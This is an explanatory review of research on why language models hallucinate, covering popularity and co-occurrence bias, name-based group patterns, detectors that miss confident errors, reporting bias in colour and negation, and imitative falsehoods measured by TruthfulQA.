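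The overshadowed answer is often still recoverable. Zhang and colleagues' decoding method, CoDA, removes a word from the question and checks which answers barely change in probability. It then penalises answers that were already likely without the word. Suppose a question asks for an African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.30 and a correct name 0.10. Without "African", these become 0.40 and 0.01. The word has multiplied Bengio's probability by 0.75 and the correct name's by 10, so CoDA selects the correct name. (These probabilities are invented.)

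Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on a task that asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual last word, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts". CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 28.8% to 41.9%.

### How often is the wrong answer the more popular one?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured how a name's popularity and its co-occurrence with the subject of a question influence models' answers. They asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the name, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia documents that contain both the name and the subject.

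When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was wrong, about 40–70% of its answers were more popular than the correct ones, depending on the topic. About 20–40% co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the correct ones did. In the five other models, the ranges were 44–79% for popularity and 5–47% for co-occurrence.

If a model drew its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the correct ones, about half would be more popular than the correct answer. For films and songs, the five other models' shares ranged from 44% to 64%, which is weak evidence of a bias towards popular answers. For basketball players' birthplaces, they ranged from 69% to 79%, which is much stronger evidence. ChatGPT showed the same bias on birthplaces, where its median wrong city had 186 Wikipedia links, compared with 75 for the correct city. On films, however, its median wrong director had only 5, compared with 21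 for the correct director, so the bias doesn't appear in every kind of question.

The baseline for co-occurrence is much lower, since a randomly chosen director usually shares no documents with a given film, so even a share of 20% is notable. But for films and songs, the five other models gave a more strongly co-occurring answer in only 5–16% of their errors, well below the 38% that Kang and Choi found for GPT-J. The questions and counting methods differ, and Ni and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in for training text they could not inspect. Still, the later results suggest that co-occurrence with the subject explains fewer errors on some kinds of question than the earlier figure implied.

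ChatGPT tended to be more confident in its wrong answers about songs when the song and the answer co-occurred more often. The rank correlation was 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of both, but for birthplaces it was only 0.04.

Correct answers usually had even stronger ties to the question than wrong ones. When ChatGPT named the right director, the director and the film appeared together in a median of 9 Wikipedia documents, compared with 2 when it named the wrong one. Across the six models, a simple cut-off on this count correctly classified 88% of the answers about films as right or wrong, so a model that stopped using co-occurrence would lose much useful evidence. Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and counts like these can't by themselves show what caused an error.

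### Competing associations within one question

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined how individual words move a model towards or away from the right answer. In their opening example, a model must choose which of two musicians, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chooses Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" may be much more strongly tied to Clapton than to Stewart in the training text, and that this tie outweighs the clue that rules Clapton out.

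They describe such ties as keys, which are associations that a question can activate and that lead to particular answers. The idea comes from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which defines a shortcut key as one that is favored by its frequency in the training text even though the evidence in the prompt favors another. Let $k_r$ be the key that leads to the right answer $y_r$, let $k_w$ be the key that leads to the wrong answer $y_w$, and let $q$ be the question. With $f$ standing for frequency in the training text, the odds of a right answer are

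$$\frac{P(y_r)}{P(y_w)} \propto \frac{f(k_r)}{f(k_w)} \times \frac{f(q \mid k_r)}{f(q \mid k_w)}$$

The first ratio compares how common the two keys are in the training text. The second compares how strongly the words of the question are tied to each key. Suppose the wrong key is three times as common, but the question is twice as strongly tied to the right one. If nothing else matters, the odds of the right answer are $1/3 \times 2 = 2/3$, so the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. If the question were four times as strongly tied to the right key, the odds would be 4/3, and the model would give the right answer more often than the wrong one.

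The general form of this equation follows from Bayes' rule, but connecting it to training frequencies requires assuming that the rest of the prompt favors neither key and that the model's associations between questions and keys follow their co-occurrence in the training text. The derivation also applies only where the model knows the relevant facts and two keys account for nearly all the probability. Tong and colleagues therefore present the equation as a model that depends on these conditions, and they test its predictions separately.

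#### Masking keywords

The main test used ScientistQA, a set of questions in which a model chooses between two scientists. It included only questions for which a separate check had shown that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned the relevant facts. Of these, the model had answered 454 wrongly and 612 correctly.

They then masked keywords about a scientist's awards, education, field, occupation or positions. To mask a word, they replaced the model's internal representation of it with an average over the whole vocabulary. They measured how much this changed the gap in average log probability per token between the wrong and right names.

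Masking a keyword changed the gap by 0.453 in the wrong answers and by 0.500 in the right ones. Masking unrelated text of the same length changed it by 0.037 and 0.000, respectively. Individual keywords therefore had a large effect on the model's choice, but no more when it was wrong than when it was right.

The associations were also about equally strong for wrong and right answers. When Tong and colleagues asked the model to describe each scientist, keywords appeared more often in descriptions of the scientist they came from than in descriptions of the other candidate, by 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 points for those it got right. Finding a strong association behind a wrong answer is therefore not enough to explain the error, since right answers also have strong associations behind them.

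What did differ was how often the keywords pulled in opposite directions. This happened in 19.3% of keyword pairs in the wrong answers and 13.7% in the right ones. The gap is modest, but a further experiment showed that these conflicts affect what the model outputs. Tong and colleagues took 91 wrong answers in which one keyword clearly favored the wrong scientist and another favored the right one, and sampled ten new answers to each question under each condition:

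| Masked words | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| Keyword favoring the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Keyword favoring the right scientist | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both keywords | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Masking a random stretch of words instead of the misleading keyword left the model's accuracy at 38.0%. The keyword was therefore a cause of many of these errors, although the model still chose the wrong scientist 44.7% of the time with the keyword masked. The improvement would probably be smaller for errors in general, because Tong and colleagues selected the 91 questions for their strong conflicts.

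They also estimated how often this kind of distraction occurs. It was the main label for 57% of errors on the ScientistQA questions whose facts the model knew, but for only 11% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions where the most common label was wrong knowledge, at 48%. The labelling rules differ between the two sets, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but competing associations are clearly not the usual explanation for errors on every set of questions.

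#### Changing the frequency of an association

Masking a word can show that it affects an answer, but not how it came to have that effect. Tong and colleagues therefore invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three existing models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on sentences about them. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. In the least skewed condition, two sentences linked the person to one institution and two to another. In the most skewed condition, 28 sentences linked the person to one of the institutions and two to the other. The remaining sentences stated neutral facts. The other person in each pair was linked to the same two institutions, with the counts reversed.

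The test prompt then gave short biographies of both people and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the institution in the question, so the institution should not have affected the answer. Tong and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong person when the question named the institution tied to that person, and compared this with its preference when the question named the other institution.

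| Model | Lowest dose | Highest dose | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope is how much this difference rises from the lowest dose to the highest, on a straight line fitted to five doses. It was positive in all nine runs, three for each model. The figures are differences in average log probability per token, so 0.564 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8 per token, and 0.064 to about 1.07. The same change in the training text therefore affected one model substantially and another slightly.

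Because only the frequencies changed, the experiment is good evidence that frequency can shift a model's preference. Tong and colleagues interpret it as a test of the first ratio in their equation, since their keys are associations and the experiment made some associations more common. But every person still appeared in exactly 40 sentences, so nobody became more popular overall. The experiment therefore demonstrates the pull of words in the question, not the pull of a famous name. It also trained only the last four layers of already pretrained models, and it measured a shift in preference rather than a rise in wrong answers.

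### Is co-occurrence a different kind of knowledge?

A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may have learned that Paris is the capital, or only that "Paris" tends to follow "capital" and "France". In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue that these are separate forms of knowledge, which models learn from different kinds of text and store in different layers.

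They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Andoria's capital is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten wordings, and the other conveyed it through a temporary clue. To illustrate with a real fact, such a passage might say that London is colored red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is colored green. France then appears equally often with all three cities, so counting words within the passage can't identify its capital.

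The models trained on direct statements gave "Copperton" a high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is", but they gave it nearly the same probability after "is not". Those trained on the indirect text distinguished the two sentences. Both versions of LLaMA 3 8B answered every simple question correctly, but they differed when they had to use the facts in other ways:

| Task | Direct statements | Indirect text |
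|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Naming the city from its animal | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Zhang, Li and Wu then undid the fine-tuning changes one layer at a time. When the model had been trained on direct statements, its answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Its multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text it was trained on. When they reset the upper two thirds and trained the model on the direct statements again, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. They suggest that the easy word pattern had reduced the loss so far that little was left to drive further learning.

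This is good evidence that a correct answer to a simple question can rest on a narrow word association, but weaker evidence that there are two distinct kinds of knowledge. Direct statements also taught the models some things they could use in other tasks, so the difference may be one of degree. The two kinds don't separate cleanly by layer either. When Zhang, Li and Wu allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change, direct statements still didn't produce flexible knowledge, and they suspect that the word associations had moved into those layers.

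Training on both versions of the text also used the same next-token objective. Learning to predict text can therefore produce either a narrow association or a fact the model can apply more widely, depending on how the text presents the information. However, Zhang, Li and Wu studied only fine-tuning, and pretraining shows a model a common fact in far more wordings than their ten templates. A rare fact may appear in only one or two wordings, which would leave the model with little to learn from except the surrounding words.

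## How can a true pattern about a group produce false statements about its members?

If a model learns that most people with French-sounding names were born in France, it may wrongly give France as the birthplace of Belgians and Swiss people with such names. The correlation is real but spurious, because a name doesn't determine where a person was born.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a pattern of this kind into training text and varied its strength.

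### The surname experiment

Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They turned the first 10,000 profiles into pretraining text using 50 templates per person, with sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell is born in Camden, NJ". They trained models resembling GPT-2 on four passes through this text, then trained them to answer questions using 30 question-and-answer pairs about each of the first 5,000 people.

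A fixed mapping links each surname to one value of an attribute, such as a birth city. With probability $\rho$, a person gets the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the program picks a value uniformly at random from all $K$ possibilities. The share of people with a given surname who have the linked value is therefore, on average,

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With 200 possible cities (a number chosen for illustration), this share is 0.5% at $\rho = 0$ and about 90% at $\rho = 0.9$.

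The number of people, the templates and the training settings were the same for every value of $\rho$, so the models differed systematically only in the strength of the pattern. The text contained no false statements, because the profiles define what is true of the invented people. The researchers planted the pattern, but no training example gave an answer about the people the models later got wrong.

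To test error detection, they took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and created a double of each by changing the middle name. The doubles don't appear in the training text, so any birthplace a model gives for one counts as a hallucination. The test therefore measures whether a detector can tell a remembered fact from a guess, not how often such guesses are false. At $\rho = 0.9$, about nine in ten new people drawn from the same population would fit the pattern.

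### What changed as the pattern grew stronger

As $\rho$ rose, the models' answers about unknown people more often matched the value linked to the surname. Anyone who knew the mapping could have predicted most of these answers, so they meet the definition of a systematic error.

The errors also became harder to detect. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors: three based on the model's output probabilities, one based on its attention patterns, and a linear probe trained on its activations to separate hallucinations from facts. They scored each by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing 0.5. Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but most had failed by $\rho = 0.9$.

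The same decline appeared in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the biographies in more natural prose, then continued SmolLM2's pretraining on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text. The failure is therefore not limited to small models trained only on templated text.

They also tried refusal fine-tuning, which adds questions about unknown people with the answer "I don't know". Afterwards, they asked the models about 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people with the same distribution of names. At higher $\rho$, the models refused fewer questions about the unknown people and answered fewer questions about the known ones correctly. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed this decline.

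The drop in accuracy on known people came almost entirely from unnecessary refusals. In a more detailed set of runs with $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9, the models gave almost no false answers about people in their training data. So the pattern did not replace facts that the models had learned well, presumably including facts about people who broke the pattern. But each person had appeared in 50 passages, and the models trained on each passage four times. The pattern may still replace facts about a real person who appears on only two or three web pages.

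Learning to refuse one kind of question did not carry over to others. For example, a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people's birthplaces did not start doing so for questions about their employers.

Features other than names can also create such a pattern. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tied a fixed question template to one attribute. Without this tie, a detector based on output probability separated facts from hallucinations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0, but its performance collapsed as the tie grew stronger.

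### Why confidence and consistency stop helping

Most detectors rely on the assumption that a model is less sure when it guesses, which a strong pattern undermines. For example, suppose there are again 200 possible cities, and a model gives each answer exactly the probability that the pattern justifies. If the answer is a single token, its perplexity, a common measure of uncertainty, is 1 divided by its probability.

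| Person | Probability of leading city | Perplexity | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, $\rho = 0$ | 0.5% | 200 | 0.5% |
| Unknown, $\rho = 0.5$ | 50% | 2.0 | 25% |
| Unknown, $\rho = 0.9$ | 90% | 1.1 | 81% |
| Known, remembered at 95% | 95% | 1.05 | 90% |

At $\rho = 0$, almost any threshold separates the unknown person from the known one. At $\rho = 0.9$, the threshold would have to lie between 90% and 95%, and ordinary differences in how well the model has learned facts about each person would make the two hard to tell apart. Asking the question repeatedly doesn't help much, because the surname raises the probability of the same city every time.

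The model in this example is perfectly calibrated, so at $\rho = 0.9$ one guess in ten is a confident error, and no measure of the model's confidence can distinguish these errors from its correct guesses.

A model's high confidence in a false statement doesn't prove that a group pattern caused the error. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory will accept many false statements with high confidence even when the facts follow no pattern.

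### Why a probe has similar trouble

A probe could in principle detect a difference that doesn't show in the output. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this on existing models and naturally occurring errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). One of their examples is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The two names often appear together, and the same association helps a model answer correctly when asked where he studied.

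They sorted the errors of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. Otherwise, the model had mostly ignored the name, and they called the error unassociated. For Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. These are the AUROC scores for telling each kind of error from correct answers:

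| Detector (Llama-3-8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Refusal training also worked better on unassociated errors. A model trained to refuse them refused 82% of new unassociated errors, while a model trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new associated errors.

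The sorting method partly favors this result, because it labels an error as associated when the error depends on the name much as a correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found the same similarity between these errors and correct answers when they corrupted other parts of the model's processing.

Their associated errors also concern different people from those in the surname experiment. These errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. A model can be misled about a famous person by other facts about that person, and about an unknown person by facts about people with similar names. Blocking the name would remove both influences, so it can't separate them.

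Errors that a model repeats across samples are hard to detect in general. *Too Consistent to Detect* counts an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all agree with the greedy one. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, a detector based on variation in meaning between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A probe that reads the model's own activations scored 0.92 and 0.79. Adding a second probe, which reads a different model's activations on the same answer, raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

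The second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors. We would expect more overlap if patterns common to all web text caused most repeated errors. However, the Llama model is five times larger and may know more of the answers. The study does not establish what causes these errors.

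Hallucination detectors can also fail because of patterns in their own training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the leading methods' performance on one benchmark came from a spurious correlation in that benchmark. All the methods analyzed performed close to chance on new kinds of data.

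### Why a learner that generalises picks up the pattern

A language model could avoid guessing from surnames by storing each person separately and inferring nothing about anyone else. Wang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to show the downsides of this approach.

Each person is a point $x$ on a sphere, and similar people lie close together. The answer $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. In one region, 99% of the answers are $+1$, and in another, 99% are $-1$. These represent surnames with a strong pattern. In the rest of the sphere, each answer is equally likely, so the only way to know an answer is to memorise it. The best prediction for an unseen person is the average answer nearby, which in the first region is

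$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

The prediction is $-0.98$ in the second region and 0 in the unpatterned region. A detector treats the prediction's absolute value as the model's confidence and flags an answer as a hallucination if that value is below a threshold.

The learner is kernel regression, which predicts an answer from the answers of similar training examples. It chooses the function $f$ that minimises

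$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors on the $N$ training examples, and the second penalises complicated functions. The kernel determines how far the influence of each example reaches. Wang and colleagues compare three versions, given enough data:

| Version | Training examples with no pattern | Unseen people in a patterned region |
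|---|---|---|
| Wide reach, with a penalty | Forgotten | Confident prediction |
| Very short reach, little or no penalty | Memorised | No prediction |
| Fits every example but stays smooth elsewhere | Memorised | Confident prediction |

With a very short reach, detection is trivial because the model predicts 0 for everyone it hasn't seen, but it has learned nothing it can apply to a new person. The last version is the closest to a language model, which must both memorise individual facts and generalise. In that version, the model's confidence for unseen people in a patterned region approaches 0.98, so any fixed threshold below that accepts the guesses.

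The proof supports a narrower conclusion about language models than Wang and colleagues' claim that any learner that generalises will have this problem. It covers answers with two possible values, smooth functions and a threshold on confidence. It extends to neural networks only in the limit of extreme width, where they behave like kernel regression, and it doesn't cover probes. It also counts every confident answer about an unseen person as a failure of detection, although 99% of those answers in a patterned region would be correct.

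Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, showed a similar trade-off in five existing models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about fictitious people. For some people, the data gave two linked facts, such as living in Paris and speaking French. For others, it gave only the first, and the models then had to supply the second. In other versions, the link was arbitrary. For example, the data gave the same programming language for everyone in a given country who had both facts listed.

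All five models learned the link between city and language almost perfectly. The correct language had an average rank of 0.13 or better among ten candidates, where 0 is first place. Gemma-2-9B also learned the arbitrary link between country and programming language, with an average rank of 0.19, but Qwen-2-7B did not, with 3.63. The models could learn links from as few as four people per group.

Huang and colleagues call the first result generalization and the second hallucination, but the training text supported both links equally well. Only outside knowledge distinguishes them, such as knowing that where people live affects which language they speak more than whether they program in Java. The researchers suggest that the models learned the realistic link more easily because they had acquired this knowledge in pretraining.

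### Checking current models with Wikipedia

Nobody can set $\rho$ for the web, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each SimpleQA question ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how much the Wikipedia articles mentioning the names and terms in the question overlapped with those mentioning the answer:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

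If 100 articles mention the first, 1,000 mention the second and 50 mention both, $J$ is 50/1,050, or about 0.05.

Wang and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by this overlap. In the groups with more overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. They also tested the detectors from the surname experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose internals are open to inspection. The detectors performed steadily worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

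In one of their examples, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" overlaps more with the wrong answer (0.0785) than with the right one (0.0099), which suggests that the model applied a pattern about computer scientists to Adve. But her name also overlaps more with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the error could have come from text about her.

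This ambiguity affects the whole check, because overlap measures how often names and terms share articles, not whether the link comes from a group, the individual or the popularity of the answer. Wikipedia is also only part of what these models learned from. Wang and colleagues did not change the overlap, so something else may explain the results. Ni and colleagues found that answers with more overlap are more often correct, so a well-calibrated model should be more confident in them on average. The surname experiment is much better evidence of a cause, while the SimpleQA results are consistent with the same cause operating in current models.

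### Errors from real names and places

Models guessed from names long before the surname experiment. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) asked BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words, for the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

They then removed questions from a test of factual knowledge when the subject's name hinted at the answer. Removing questions whose answer appeared in the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, lowered BERT's score from 29.2% to 22.3%. Removing questions about people whose first or last name BERT associated with the correct answer lowered it only slightly further, to 20.2%. This second filter applied only to questions about people, but it removed more than half of those about native language and nationality. Guessing from the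 name often works for these topics, so training would reinforce it.

Similar errors occur with place names. *DLAMA* (2023) reports that a version of BERT answered "Madrid" to more than half of the questions about where South Americans were born or died, perhaps because their names are hard to distinguish from Spanish ones. Post-training as an assistant can't explain these errors, because BERT had none.

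Names can even outweigh information in the prompt. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the prompt stated that Li Wei lived in Russia, but Mistral-7B answered according to the cultural origin of the name. This single example doesn't show how often the error happens.

More recent work tests how well models can infer nationality when that is the task. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), language models scored up to 0.776 across 99 nationalities, and their mistakes tended to be near misses. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) tested a method in which a model first recalls famous people with the same name. This reduced errors between distant regions but introduced a new bias towards the nationalities of famous namesakes, such as labelling some Algerians as French.

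*NameBERT* (2026) examined 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answers are people's names, to see whether models substitute, say, English names for Japanese ones. GPT-4o answered only 33.6% correctly, but its wrong names had roughly the same mix of origins as the correct ones, which is evidence against a broad shift towards English names. The model could still be guessing from group patterns, because giving the wrong Japanese name to a question about Japan leaves the mix unchanged. GPT-4o's accuracy varied considerably between groups and was not highest for English names, although they were the most common.

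## What does a model learn when its training text is selective or false?

In the surname experiment, the training text gave the same six facts about every person, and all of them were true. In ordinary text, writers leave out most of what is true, and some of what they write is false. A model trained to match such text can pick up errors from both the omissions and the false statements.

### What writers leave out

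People seldom write that a banana is yellow, because their readers already know. A writer who mentions the color probably has a reason, such as the banana being green and not ready to eat. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the gap between how often something happens or is true and how often people write about it.

In about a trillion words of web text that Google collected around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. The text referred to people's eyes about 390 times as often as to their spleens. It mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

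Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for such gaps. One is a rule of conversation, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The other is that writers choose subjects that interest people, such as murder rather than breathing.

Omissions can also depend on what the writer has already said. Someone who describes a woman as a Canadian citizen will rarely add that she was born in Canada, but may well call her an Egyptian-born Canadian if she was born in Egypt. A model that estimated the number of foreign-born Canadians from such sentences would overestimate it, even though every sentence was true.

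Text can imply facts that it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" suggests that most trees have some. Gordon and Van Durme proposed collecting common knowledge from sentences like these. A program that only counts neighboring words would miss this knowledge.

### Colors in text and in models

Color is a convenient test because researchers can ask people what color things are and compare their answers with the text. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of 11 colors.

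Writers named an object's color less often when the reader could guess it, as reporting bias would predict. In the Google books, a color word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any color, such as shirts.

Paik and colleagues then tested three families of models trained only on text: GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For objects with one typical color, the best model in each family chose that color 34–43% of the time. Picking whichever color most often preceded the object's name in the Google books would have been right 44% of the time. Overall, the models' color predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings.

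In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked RoBERTa for the color of most bananas, and it ranked green first. A model can learn this systematic error from true text, since the writers who mentioned green bananas had presumably seen them.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on much larger models. These are the results for three sizes of Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt:

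| Parameters | Typical color correct | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Word counts alone gave the right color for 36.3% of the objects. For objects with one typical color, the largest PaLM model scored 80.8% and the largest GPT-3 model 82.3%. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red. They attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or to how Paik and colleagues built the data set.

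Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) found in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* that larger models were no better at visual facts. But they tested much smaller models than the other study did, so the two results are compatible. They also give an example of how crude word counts can be. Wikipedia links penguins most often with blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

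Nobody has shown what the larger models learned that the smaller ones missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may remember longer passages that describe an object's color, or may have learned that writers don't usually use "most" with an unusual color. The word counts covered only phrases of two or three words from books and Wikipedia, not the models' training text. Still, the results show that a model can overcome a skew in neighboring words without seeing a picture.

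### Omission in recent models

More recent work on color looks at the opposite error, where a model defaults to an object's usual color when a different one is specified. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) selected nouns for which language models consistently choose the usual color over a less common one. It then inserted information about the less common color into a model's internal activations and checked whether the model reported it. *GenColorBench* (2025) found that image generators follow color instructions much less accurately for animals, fruit and vegetables than for clothes or vehicles, and keep drawing bananas yellow. Image generators learn from pictures with captions, and a picture of a banana shows its color even if the caption doesn't mention it.

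Other omissions are harder to make up for. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text. They set color aside as an easier case because black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, so a model can learn the color from one object and apply it to another. "Before" is harder to learn this way because the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, describe where one thing is relative to another. The word "black" appears in 3.2%.

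Captions rarely say what is absent from a picture, so the models made systematic errors on negation. In one test, a model had to choose the one true caption among four that each described an object as "not" having some property. Guessing would score 25%, but five sizes of CLIP, a model trained on LAION, scored 12–13%. They tended to ignore the word "not" and choose a caption naming a property that the object did have. More data and more parameters helped very little.

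OpenAI's o1 scored 65% on negation and 98% on spatial relations. Developers of such models don't publish their training data, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

Kamath and colleagues also had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard data set, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to something before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Writers can therefore supply the missing information, but they usually leave it out unless asked.

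The evidence that better captions would fix the models is weaker. Fine-tuning one model on data with 39% counting examples raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while fine-tuning it on the same amount of data with 6.9% counting examples raised the score to 50.7%.

News coverage is selective too. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that the behavior of two families of language models when forecasting conflicts correlated with the media attention each conflict zone received. This may be because the models had read less about some wars than others, but the researchers couldn't check this without access to the training data. Their measure of attention also missed coverage in languages such as Arabic, French and Swahili.

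### Falsehoods that people repeat

A model can also state a falsehood because many people have written it. When Lin and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 model what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A model that imitates human text better could be more likely to give that answer. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods and contrasted them with errors that come from poor learning, such as GPT-3 giving 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learned more from its training text would be less likely to make that mistake.

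Omissions in the training text probably make a model more likely to learn false claims. Few people bother to write that breaking a mirror has no effect on luck, so the text rarely contradicts the superstition.

TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues built to measure such errors, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. An answer such as "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

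The largest models tested in 2021 were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This could be partly because Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. But larger models did better on questions of the same form that did not involve a misconception, which supports the explanation that the models were imitating people's false beliefs.

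Scores have since risen a great deal. In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance close to a human baseline. The comparison is loose because the human baseline came from written answers, while the model chose between two options.

High scores on the multiple-choice versions are also hard to interpret. In the original version, several wrong options could be paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by avoiding options that resembled each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a version that pairs each right answer with one wrong answer of similar length and format. *Judging by the Cover* reports that even in this version, a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones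 without the question, using six features such as word count and whether the answer opens with a negation.

Some of the answer key is also disputed. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of TruthfulQA's creators acknowledged that the benchmark contains mistakes but rejected a reader's claim that there were many.

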